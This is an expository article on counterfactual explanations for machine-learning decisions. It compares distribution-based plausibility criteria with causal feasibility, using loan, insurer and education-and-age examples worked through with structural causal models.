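# Should counterfactual explanations respect the causal structure of the data, or only its distribution?

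## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what could it mean for one to be realistic?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which feature values would have had to differ for a model to give a different output. Suppose a bank's model adds four times a loan applicant's savings to her salary, and the bank lends if the total reaches £100,000. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has saved £11,000 scores £84,000, so the bank refuses her. One counterfactual explanation of the refusal is "if your savings had been £15,000, you would have got the loan". Another is "if your salary had been £56,000, you would have got the loan". Both statements are true of the model, and she can understand either without knowing the formula. That is much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations, since real models may have millions of parameters.

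Her actual features, £40,000 and £11,000, are the factual instance. An altered version that receives the desired prediction, such as £40,000 and £15,000, is a counterfactual instance.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that people should routinely receive such explanations of automated decisions. Lawyers were then arguing over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a "right to explanation", and the proposal offered a way to explain a decision without revealing the model's inner workings. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change for a better result next time. Much of the later disagreement about causality arises because writers focus on different purposes.

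### The nearest input that changes the decision

Many different inputs would have got the applicant her loan, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to take the nearest. In the form that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give it, the task is to

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x).

Here x is the factual instance, x′ a candidate, h the model's decision and d a measure of distance. The condition on the right is validity: a counterfactual instance is valid if the model really does give it the other decision. Wachter and colleagues wrote the same idea as a penalty. Their search minimises

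λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's numerical output and y′ the output the person wants. The first term grows as the output misses its target. The search starts with some weight λ, finds the best x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough.

The choice of distance determines which valid candidate a person is told about. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median of how far people in the data lie from the feature's median, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose the MAD is £8,000 for salary and £3,000 for savings. Raising the applicant's savings by £4,000 gives a distance of 4,000/3,000, or about 1.33, while raising her salary by £16,000 gives 2, so she is told about savings. If the MAD of savings were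 £1,500, the savings change would have a distance of 2.67, and she would be told about salary instead. Minimising plain Euclidean distance would change both, salary by about £941 and savings by about £3,765, which is harder to take in. Minimising a sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which is partly why Wachter and colleagues chose their distance.

They also found problems with distance measures in practice. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and then looked for inputs that would give an average prediction. With squared Euclidean distance, and with race restricted to its two permitted values, the search returned meaningless grade averages, such as 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7, and −1.6 for another student. The MAD-weighted distance kept grade averages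 the same and changed the exam scores, but for the two black students among the five it also changed race. "If you had been white" is good evidence for someone who wants to contest the decision, but it is useless as advice because the student can't act on it.

### Why the original proposal left causality out

Wachter and colleagues defined a counterfactual explanation as a claim about what the model would have returned if some variables had taken different values and the rest had stayed the same. They regarded it as a strength that the approach "does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world".

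Part of the reason is philosophical. They based counterfactual explanations on a pattern from theories of knowledge: if q were false, S would not believe p. Their example is someone who trusts another person for being a Capricorn. It can be true that the believer would not have trusted a Leo, even though star signs have no effect on honesty, because the statement describes the believer. In the same way, a counterfactual explanation describes the model, so we can establish it without knowing what causes what in the world.

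A second reason is that people can use these explanations to check their own data for mistakes. If a clerk typed £40,000 where the applicant's true salary is £56,000, correcting the entry doesn't change the savings figure in the file. Holding everything else constant is then right, and a causal model of how salaries affect savings would wrongly adjust that figure.

Their main reason was that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to lay people. Their second test used medical data with eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and they doubted that a company could work out how such measurements depend on one another, or that it would need to. They accepted that causal counterfactuals might help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment will move a patient out of a risk group. This concession applies to more than experts, because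 a refused applicant who wants to know what to do next is in much the same position as the doctor.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) uses the non-causal definition and notes that causal models are often unknown in practice. It also reports that all existing work on the computational complexity of counterfactual explanations covers only the non-causal case.

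### Plausible, actionable, causally feasible

Wachter and colleagues wrote that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as its being close to the original input. They knew that tiny, invisible changes to a photograph can make a network mislabel it, apparently because the altered image falls just outside the space of real images. But "possible" can mean several things, and authors have conflated them ever since.

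A counterfactual instance is plausible if it is likely under the data distribution, meaning that it lies on the data manifold, the region of feature space where real data are found. In a lending example from *P2CE*, de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026) note that young people with large investments are rare, so an explanation should not depend on a young applicant becoming one. Their method screens out such profiles with an outlier detector. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, found that researchers enforce plausibility in different ways. Some keep each feature within its permitted range, some keep the whole instance in a dense region, and some pick a real person from the dataset or someone close to one. The range check is the weakest because it allows unlikely combinations of permitted values, such as a 19-year-old with £2 million in shares.

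A change is actionable if the person concerned can deliberately make it. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define a set A(x) of actions open to each person x, and search only within that set. A feature is immutable if no change to it is permitted, and conditionally immutable if this is true for some people but not others. For example, someone without a doctorate can gain one, but someone who has one cannot lose it. They also say a lender should not treat marital status as actionable, so the set reflects judgement as well as physical fact. Their sample advice to a refused borrower includes reducing the number of credit cards from five to three and debt from $3,250 to $1,000. They object that the method of Wachter and colleagues does not limit changes to actionable ones and can tell people to change what they cannot.

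The last requirement is causal feasibility. A counterfactual instance is causally feasible if it can be reached from the factual instance by a change that obeys the causal relations among the features. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) gives the example of a loan applicant whose explanation raises her education to a master's degree but leaves her age unchanged. A degree takes years to earn, so nobody can make that change, even though many people her age may hold the degree.

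An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera give the example of a credit score. There may well be people like the applicant with a higher score, so a higher score is plausible, but she cannot set it directly. It can still rise if she does other things, such as paying her debts on time, so an explanation that mentions it is causally feasible without being directly actionable. Conversely, as Karimi and colleagues note in the survey, someone can take steps that are fully within reach and end up with a profile so unusual that the model's training data contains hardly anything like it, and the model's prediction may be unreliable.

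Researchers use the word "feasible" in different senses. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, tie it to data density. They doubt that points in sparse regions are feasible in practice, because the data contain no precedents for them, and they look for a path of change that runs through dense regions. Mahajan and colleagues (2019) call feasibility "fundamentally a causal concept" that statistical constraints alone cannot capture. Ustun and colleagues call an action feasible if the person can take it, and Karimi and colleagues, in their survey, treat feasibility and actionability as the same thing.

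Usage has not settled since. Four papers from 2026 show the spread:

- de Oliveira and colleagues call a change feasible if the individual can achieve it, and measure this by distance.
- Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, require actionability and causal constraints together, and expressly leave plausibility out.
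- Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, combine hard rules from people who know the field with softer ones inferred from the dataset by causal methods.
- *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) uses the word for actions that a person could realistically carry out, inside a framework that is causal already.

The meaning of "plausible" also varies. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) measures plausibility against a causal graph learned from data, which is close to what others call causal feasibility. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021) listed the need for a common vocabulary among the field's unsolved problems in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*. The problem remains unsolved, so the results of two papers that both report "feasible" counterfactuals may have nothing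 in common.

### A causal model of salary and savings

To say precisely what causal feasibility demands, one needs a way to write down causal relations. The standard tool is the structural causal model (SCM), which consists of a graph and a set of equations. For the loan applicant the graph has a single arrow, from salary to savings. Write S for salary and B for savings, and let the equations be

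S := U
B := 0.2 × S + V.

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left, so here salary affects savings but not the reverse. Each extra £1,000 of salary adds £200 to savings. U and V are background variables that stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. V might include thrift, low rent or gifts from relatives.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. For example, do(S = 50,000) replaces the first equation with S := 50,000, and savings then change according to the second. The intervention do(B = 15,000) removes the arrow into savings and leaves salary unchanged.

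Intervening to change a value differs from selecting people who already have that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices that it is on learns something about the season, but switching it on does not change the season. Likewise, applicants with £15,000 in the bank earn more on average than those with £11,000, but giving someone £4,000 would not raise their earnings. A dataset by itself shows only such associations, not the effects of intervening.

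The applicant wants to know what her own savings would have been on a higher salary, say £50,000. A structural counterfactual answers this by keeping her background variables as they were, using a three-step procedure developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

1. **Abduction.** Work out her background variables from what is known about her. U is 40,000, and V = B − 0.2 × S = 11,000 − 8,000 = 3,000. She has £3,000 more than her salary alone accounts for.
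2. **Action.** Apply the intervention do(S = 50,000), which replaces the first equation and leaves the second alone.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with her own V. Savings come to 0.2 × 50,000 + 3,000 = £13,000.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera write this structural counterfactual as F_A(F⁻¹(x)), where F computes the features from the background variables, F⁻¹ is its inverse, and F_A is the same function after the action A. For the applicant, F⁻¹ turns (40,000, 11,000) into (40,000, 3,000), and F_A turns that into (50,000, 13,000).

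Abduction, the first step, makes the answer specific to her. If V averages zero across all applicants, a typical person on £50,000 has saved £10,000, and a calculation without abduction would have given her that figure and left out the £3,000. The inverse F⁻¹ does not always exist, because several settings of the background variables may fit the same person. In that case, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out, abduction gives a probability distribution over those settings, and prediction gives a distribution over outcomes.

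The result also depends heavily on the equations, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns. Suppose thrift acts as a savings rate rather than a fixed sum, so that B := V × S. The same applicant then has V = 11,000/40,000 = 0.275, and on £50,000 she would have saved £13,750, even though the graph and the facts about her are unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts Pearl's procedure with another way to read a counterfactual, which keeps every equation and changes the background variables instead.

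For this loan, the causal model changes the predicted decision. Under the model, a salary of £50,000 brings the applicant's savings to £13,000 and her total to £102,000, so the bank lends. Under the definition of Wachter and colleagues, her savings stay at £11,000 and her total is £94,000, so the bank refuses her again. In an SCM, this second calculation is also an intervention, do(S = 50,000, B = 11,000), which overrides the equations for both salary and savings. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that people who take ordinary counterfactual explanations as advice are assuming interventions of this kind, and propose searching instead for the least demanding intervention that would change the decision.

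The two sides disagree about which calculation should determine what the bank tells her. Critics of the distributional approach hold that an explanation should exclude any change that the causal relations among the features don't allow, even if the resulting profile is common. Their opponents reply that the explanation is about the model, whose output depends only on its inputs, so an input that is valid and close to the data is realistic enough.

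## What does keeping a counterfactual close to the data achieve?

Researchers added the plausibility requirement because the search for the nearest valid input may find a tiny change that flips the model's decision for no good reason, or a combination of values that nobody has.

### How the nearest input goes wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a model misclassify it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same optimisation problem yields both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, because both require a small change that moves the model's output to a chosen value. A refused loan applicant has an explanation if she learns that she would have got the loan with a higher salary and one fewer outstanding debt, but she has found an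 adversarial example if she gets it by claiming two more pets than she owns. Freiesleben argues that much of the difference is that the model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual instance correctly. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two "formally equivalent" and say the difference is whether people can interpret what has changed.

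Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, measured the likeness. If a model's score is linear, w·x + b, the nearest input with score s lies a straight step away along the weights:

x′ = x + (s − w·x − b) w / ‖w‖².

They proved that the search of Wachter and colleagues and two standard attacks all take this step under suitable settings. They then ran the methods on records of criminal defendants and on census data, ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between the Wachter-style search and the attacks was above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

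This failure is easy to see in images, though it would be hard to notice in a table of numbers. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that an adversarial image often meets both formal requirements for a counterfactual, validity and closeness, while looking unchanged to a person.

The other failure is unlikely combinations of features, which arise because ordinary distance ignores how features vary together. Suppose two features, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.95, and the model uses only the first, approving anyone who reaches 2. For an average person at (0, 0), the nearest valid input is (2, 0). If the data follow a normal distribution, the point (2, 1.9) is 38% further away but about a hundred million times more likely, since people with a 2 on the first feature average 1.9 on the second. *Rethinking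 Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for linear models and normally distributed data, the usual objective amounts to assuming that counterfactuals scatter around the factual instance, regardless of where the data lie. Under common settings, nearly all of these counterfactuals can fall where the data have almost no probability.

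A model's predictions are less reliable in regions with little data. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore warn that a borrower whose recommended changes put them in such a region may get the loan and then default.

### From a penalty to a search inside a generative model

An early remedy used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. An autoencoder rebuilds inputs like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error gives a rough measure of distance from the data manifold. The contrastive explanation method (CEM) of Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, adds that error to the objective. In the notation used so far, it minimises

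c·L(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂².

L falls as the model's prediction moves away from the original. The middle terms keep the change small and limit it to a few features, and the last term is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. For this kind of explanation, CEM can only add to the input. Given a handwritten 3, for example, it finds a short stroke at the top that would change the prediction to a 5.

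Dhurandhar and colleagues used the autoencoder only for the digits. Their brain-scan dataset was too small to train one. In their third dataset, of company invoices, every permitted combination of values seemed reasonable, so the penalty would have had nothing to exclude. Even where the penalty is used, a large enough improvement in the other terms can outweigh it.

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) introduces REVISE, which builds the restriction into the search space. Ideally, REVISE would find the nearest valid x′ with p(x′) > t, where p is the density of the data and t is a threshold. Since p is unknown, it relies on a generative model, usually a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns an instance into a short code z, and the decoder G turns codes into instances that look like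 the training data. REVISE searches over these codes and decodes them into candidate counterfactuals.

1. Encode the factual instance x to get a starting code.
2. Adjust the code in small steps to reduce ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ d(x, G(z)). The first term measures how far the model is from the favourable decision, and the second is the distance from x.
3. Stop when the model gives G(z) the favourable decision, and return G(z).

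The search can return only what the decoder produces, so how realistic the result is depends on how good the decoder is. Changing the code also tends to alter many features at once. On a dataset of credit-card clients, REVISE changed a median of nine attributes, compared with two for the method of Ustun and colleagues. The shorter advice was not obviously better, since for one client it meant raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. But for the same client, REVISE proposed a latest bill of about 2,060 and a largest bill over six months of about 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out themselves. The decoder had learned roughly how bills vary together, but not that a maximum cannot be smaller than one of the values it covers.

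Autoencoders remain in use: Markou and colleagues built their 2026 method on a modified variational autoencoder.

### Paths through dense regions

REVISE constrains where the search ends, and FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, also constrains the route. In their example, two candidates both lie in dense regions. A gap in the data separates the factual instance from the nearer candidate, while a continuous band of data points connects it to the further one, so FACE selects the further one.

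To find such routes, FACE treats each training instance as a node in a graph. It joins two instances if they lie within a chosen distance ε of each other, and gives the link between xᵢ and xⱼ the cost

w(p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2)) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where p̂ is an estimate of the density, taken here at the midpoint, and w makes sparse regions expensive. In their experiments w was the negative logarithm. A link whose midpoint has density 0.5 then costs 0.69 per unit of length, and one with density 0.01 costs 4.6, so a detour through the denser region pays off even if it is six times as long. Two variants avoid estimating density and use the spacing of neighbouring points instead.

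The user then sets a minimum density and a minimum model confidence for the endpoint. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path to any training instance that meets both. The user can also delete links, such as those between people of different sexes. Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of which links to delete essential, since density alone would not rule those steps out.

The evidence for FACE was slight. It came from an artificial dataset and from handwritten digits, where a 0 passes through other 0s on its way to an 8. Storing links between all pairs of instances also takes memory that grows with the square of the number of instances, which is why *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran FACE on only a fraction of its data. And because every step on the path is a real training instance, an explanation can expose somebody's record. *Counterfactual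 Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) responded with a version that uses only the data near each step. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) takes up the same idea with other tools. It notes that practical versions of FACE check density only at the midpoint of each link, or use measures that don't use likelihood.

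### Explicit densities

Much of the recent work estimates the density directly, often with a normalising flow. This is a neural network that turns simple random noise z into data through invertible steps, x = g(z). Because the steps can run backwards, the density of any instance follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂g/∂z|.

The last term corrects for stretching. If g doubles the value of a single feature, it spreads the same probability over twice the range and so halves the density.

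With such a p in hand, the constraint that Joshi and colleagues could only approximate becomes something a search can optimise. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, minimise

d(x, x′) + λ [max(0.5 + ε − P(y′|x′), 0) + max(t − p(x′|y′), 0)].

P(y′|x′) is the model's probability for the desired class y′, p(x′|y′) is the density among instances of that class, and ε is now a small safety margin. Each term in the brackets drops to zero once its condition holds, so the search doesn't push for more confidence or density than required. The threshold t is set at the median density of the training data, which is strict because about half of the real instances would fail it.

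*DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) generates counterfactuals without a search. For each training instance, the method finds the nearest instances with the desired prediction, and it trains a flow to generate neighbours like these. The trained flow produced counterfactuals for 100 people in 0.12 seconds, while REVISE took more than 1,000 seconds.

Several papers from 2026 extend these ideas. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on how much a set of models agree, so that an explanation does not depend on the quirks of a single model. Two papers from October use flow matching, which learns to move points from one distribution to another and does not need invertible steps. *FlowCF* (2026) applies it to tables with both numbers and categories, and is designed to change few features. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses it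 to generate plausible images. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that its counterfactuals are more plausible. This cut a measure of implausibility by about 10% on three real tabular datasets and had no significant effect on two others.

### What plausibility gains and costs

A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, divides plausibility measures into those that test whether an instance is an outlier and those that compute its distance to real instances. A common outlier test is the local outlier factor (LOF), which divides the average local density around an instance's nearest neighbours by the local density around the instance itself. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value of 3 means that the density around the neighbours is, on average, three times as high as around the instance. *ACE* (2025) discards any candidate with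 a LOF above about 1.5.

Wielopolski and colleagues compared their method with older ones on seven numerical datasets. These are the averages for one of them, a set of small digit images with 64 features scaled from 0 to 1, with logistic regression as the model.

| Method | Above density threshold | LOF | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 8% | 1.20 | 2.47 | 1.20 |
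| CEM | 1% | 1.23 | 5.28 | 1.38 |
| Search guided by typical class members | 11% | 1.09 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| Recombined features of real cases | 18% | 1.02 | 16.28 | 3.09 |
| Normalising flow | 100% | 1.12 | 8.27 | 1.33 |

The flow's total change was more than three times that of the Wachter-style search, but its Euclidean distance was only 11% greater. This suggests that the flow made smaller changes to many more features, which would make its explanation harder for a person to use.

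The 100% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same flow sets the target of the search and scores the results. The gain is much smaller when measured by LOF, and two of the older methods do better than the flow by that measure. The two measures give opposite results on a dataset of audits, where 99% of the flow's counterfactuals passed the density threshold but their average LOF was over 40 million.

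In these comparisons, plausible counterfactuals are not always farther from the factual instance. On data about law students, the flow's counterfactuals were closer to the factual instances than those of the Wachter-style search (a total change of 0.37 against 0.45), and all of them passed the density threshold, compared with 39% of the search's. Adding a constraint can't bring the nearest counterfactual closer, so the unconstrained search must have failed to find the nearest one. Some of the reported advantage of newer methods therefore comes from better optimisation.

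Furman and colleagues found a similar pattern on bank-marketing data. Their flow had a better outlier score than the Wachter-style search (0.28 against 0.89 on a logarithmic scale) and made smaller changes to numerical features. But it changed half of the categorical features, while the Wachter-style search changed none.

In images, density and realism can diverge widely. In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) estimate density over an autoencoder's codes. On digits, their counterfactuals had a higher log density than those from REVISE (about −121 against −136) but were further from the originals (16.0 against 13.8). On photographs of faces, REVISE had the higher log density, but its images were much further from the originals on a standard measure of visual difference (0.95 against 0.21).

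Keeping counterfactuals close to the data can also improve their validity, a benefit separate from realism. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) studied cases where several models fit the same data and found that discouraging low-density regions generally made counterfactuals valid more often. A density signal specific to the desired class worked better than general outlier scores.

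Counterfactuals kept close to the data can still resemble adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method that searches an autoencoder's latent codes with an attack that searches a generative model in the same way. The two have identical objectives if they share a generative model and every feature can change, and in the experiments their rank correlations averaged between 0.90 and 1.00. Under Freiesleben's definition, the difference depends on whether the model's prediction for the new instance is correct. A correct prediction is more likely where the data are dense, but it is not guaranteed.

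### What the methods guarantee

A density threshold guarantees that the endpoint x′ scores at least t on the estimated density. REVISE guarantees only that x′ is an output of a decoder trained to imitate the data, and CEM only penalises departures from the data. All three criteria depend on x′ alone, and the factual instance enters through the distance term. A profile with a £56,000 salary therefore counts as equally plausible for someone who earns £15,000 and someone who earns £40,000.

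When Furman and colleagues tested their method on census data, it changed age appreciably in 83% of explanations, sex in 20% and race in 17%, because there are people with those other values who have the desired prediction. When the user marked these features as fixed, the figures fell to between 4% and 7%, but not to zero, because the method only discourages such changes.

FACE guarantees more, because the endpoint and every intermediate point on its path are real training instances. Each step is short and, judging by its midpoint, passes through a populated region. But the instances are different people, each recorded once, so none of them need ever have moved from one point on the path to the next.

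## Can a change look likely in the data and still be impossible?

In one example from Mahajan and colleagues, an explanation gives a 30-year-old applicant a Master's degree without making her any older. It passes two tests that earlier methods relied on, because it changes only something people can act on and others in the data may share the resulting profile. Another of their examples lowers an applicant's age by three years. This is impossible, but the data probably include people like her who are one, two and three years younger, so every step of the path runs through a populated region, as FACE requires.

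Both examples satisfy statistical constraints, so Mahajan and colleagues add causal ones. Under their definition of "global feasibility", a counterfactual instance must be valid, the change from the factual instance must satisfy every constraint that the causal model entails, and features with no causes in the model must stay within their normal range. The normal range can be learned from data, since no dataset contains a 300-year-old, but the constraints on change require outside knowledge. Mahajan and colleagues treat personal limits, such as family ties that keep someone in one city, as a separate "local" requirement.

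The credit score that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera discuss is a subtler case. The applicant can raise her score, but only by changing something that affects it, and she can't learn what that is from the number of people who already have a high score.

### One distribution, two causal models

These examples appeal to common sense about ages, degrees and credit. Two features are enough to prove the general point.

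Suppose a health insurer scores its customers on exercise, X₁, and sleep quality, X₂, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two scores are jointly normal with correlation 0.6. The insurer's model gives a discount if X₁ + X₂ is at least 3, so a customer at (0, 0), who is average on both, doesn't get one.

Perhaps exercise improves sleep. The equations could then be

X₁ := U₁
X₂ := 0.6 × X₁ + U₂,

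where U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.64. Or perhaps good sleep gives people the energy to exercise:

X₂ := V₂
X₁ := 0.6 × X₂ + V₁,

where V₂ and V₁ are independent normal variables with the same mean and variances 1 and 0.64. Both pairs of equations produce exactly the same data. Each feature has variance 1 (in the dependent one, 0.36 + 0.64), the correlation is 0.6, and the density is proportional to

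exp(−(x₁² − 1.2x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 1.28).

Suppose the customer now raises her exercise to 2. Her background variables are all 0, since she is average on both features. If exercise improves sleep, do(X₁ = 2) raises her sleep to 1.2 and her total to 3.2, and she gets the discount. If sleep affects exercise instead, the intervention overrides the equation for exercise and leaves her sleep at 0. Her total is then 2, and the insurer refuses her the discount again.

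The density at (2, 1.2) is about three times the density at (2, 0), whichever causal model is true. A method that favours likely instances will therefore prefer (2, 1.2) under both models, although under one of them extra exercise won't take her there. Density thresholds, decoders trained to imitate the data and paths through dense regions can't fix this, because they depend only on the distribution, the factual instance and the candidate, which are the same under both models. Any such test must give the same result for (2, 1.2) in both cases, and one of those results is wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the insurer already knows the distribution exactly by assumption.

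If exercise is the only thing the customer can change, the points she can reach lie on the line x₂ = 0.6x₁ under one model and on x₂ = 0 under the other. The lines cross only at (0, 0), where she started, so no change is possible under both models. A hidden common cause, such as a stressful job that harms both sleep and exercise, could also produce the same correlation. More exercise would then leave her sleep at 0, as in the second model.

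The example assumes that the customer can change only her exercise. If she could also set her sleep directly, she could reach any point under either model, and the causal model would affect only how much she had to do. If exercise improves sleep, raising exercise to 1.875 is enough to earn the discount. If it doesn't, she must raise exercise to 3 or work on her sleep too. Density is therefore most misleading about which changes are possible when people can't set some of the features directly.

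The normal distribution keeps the arithmetic simple, but the problem is general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a theorem that Bareinboim and others published in 2022: for almost all SCMs, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions or the answers to counterfactual questions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) gives a version for causal models built from neural networks. For almost any true SCM, there is a network that matches the SCM's observational data perfectly but behaves differently under intervention.

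Even experiments can't settle some counterfactuals. Suppose half the people who take a course pass an exam, and half of those who don't take it pass too. The course may affect nobody, or it may help half of the people and harm the other half. A randomised trial would give the same results in both cases, but someone who failed without the course would have passed with it only in the second case.

Some assumptions make it possible to infer the causal direction from the data. One is that the data follow an additive noise model, in which each feature is a function of its causes plus independent noise. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports that such a model rarely fits in both directions, and that linear relations with normal noise are the well-known exception. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that a joint normal distribution is elliptical, so it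 has no asymmetry to indicate which feature is the cause. *Causal Inference* (2025) states that only one direction fits if the noise is normal but the relation is curved.

The insurer example is thus a special case among additive noise models. But additive noise is an assumption about how the features arise, and the distribution alone can't establish it. *Causal Inference* also warns that the assumption can fail when an unobserved variable lies on the path between cause and effect, as one nearly always does in practice.

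### When density is a reasonable substitute

Many researchers still use closeness to the data as evidence that a change is possible. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, require a counterfactual instance to come from the data manifold and "thus be achievable in real life". They say modelling the causal structure is often impractical, and that plausibility and actionability can serve as a proxy for it. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) also says that following the observed correlations ensures "feasibility and realism".

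In the insurer example, this substitute works if exercise improves sleep. The most likely sleep score for someone who exercises at level 2 is then 1.2, the same score the average customer would get by changing her exercise to that level. Density is a good guide in this case because the customer changes exercise, which is a cause of how well she sleeps.

Density is a worse guide for unusual people. A customer at (0, 1) sleeps better than her exercise would predict, so her U₂ is 1. Raising her exercise to 2 takes her to (2, 2.2), but the most likely sleep score at that exercise level is still 1.2. If sleep drives exercise, density is misleading even for the average customer. Sokol and colleagues would also require actionability, which they define to include checking that the changes are compatible with one another. Someone has to supply the knowledge for that check, and much of it is causal.

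Requiring high density can also rule out changes that people can make. If sleep drives exercise, the customer can earn her discount by raising her exercise to 3, which takes her to (3, 0). Only about one in 80 people who exercise that much sleep as badly as she does, and the density at (3, 0) is less than a thousandth of its value at the centre. She would get the discount, since the insurer applies the same formula to everyone, but it is less certain that she deserves it, because the insurer has seen few customers like her.

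A change can therefore be plausible, causally feasible, both or neither. In the table's visa example, which comes from Karimi and colleagues, the United States refuses a Middle Eastern PhD student a visa for a conference but grants one to similar students from other countries.

| | Causally feasible | Not causally feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A borrower's credit score rises after she pays her debts on time. | The refused student has a different birthplace. |
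| **Not plausible** | A customer raises her exercise to 3 while her sleep stays average, because sleep drives exercise. | A borrower's age becomes 300. |

### Age, education and time

Mahajan and colleagues say that raising one's education takes years and so "causes age to increase". In an SCM, that means an arrow from education to age, so in the Master's example, do(education = Master's) would make the applicant older. But she will be 32 in two years whether or not she studies, so studying isn't what makes her older.

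Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, reverse the causal arrow between education and age. In their causal model of loan applicants, education depends on gender and age, so do(education = Master's) leaves age unchanged and produces the counterfactual that Mahajan and colleagues wanted to rule out.

Time connects the two features. A degree takes about two years, and everyone ages two years in that time. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) calls the example a violation of causal constraints, but explains it only by the years the degree takes to earn. A suitable rule would limit transitions by letting education rise to this level only if age rises by at least two years. The ban on getting younger is also a rule about transitions. An ordinary SCM does not forbid do(age = 27) for a woman of 30.

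Both examples therefore show that density is not enough, but they don't show that a causal graph without time would do better. The insurer example does show this, because its two models differ only in the direction of the arrow.

Whether the change in the Master's example is possible also depends on whether the explanation is about the past or the future. "If you had taken the degree in your twenties, you would have got the loan" describes a possible past, in which the applicant is 30 today and has a Master's. If she starts the degree now, she can't have it at 30, because she will be at least 32 when she finishes. Taking the degree earlier would still have had other causal effects, since two years of study would have meant two fewer years of work and perhaps lower savings.

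"If you had been three years younger" is ambiguous even as a statement about the past. It could mean that the applicant was born three years later, or that she applied three years ago. In the second case, the bank would also have seen her old salary and savings.

Statements about the past can be useful even when people can't act on them. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) describes "diagnostic" explanations, which identify the circumstances that would have had to differ, whether or not anyone can change them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to overturn a past one. An applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to her at 27 can't act on that fact to get a loan, but it may give her grounds to complain of age discrimination.

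### When a truth about the past predicts the future

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera object that researchers often infer what should be done in the future from "what would have had to be in the past". They note that a structural counterfactual can answer both questions if the laws governing the world stay the same.

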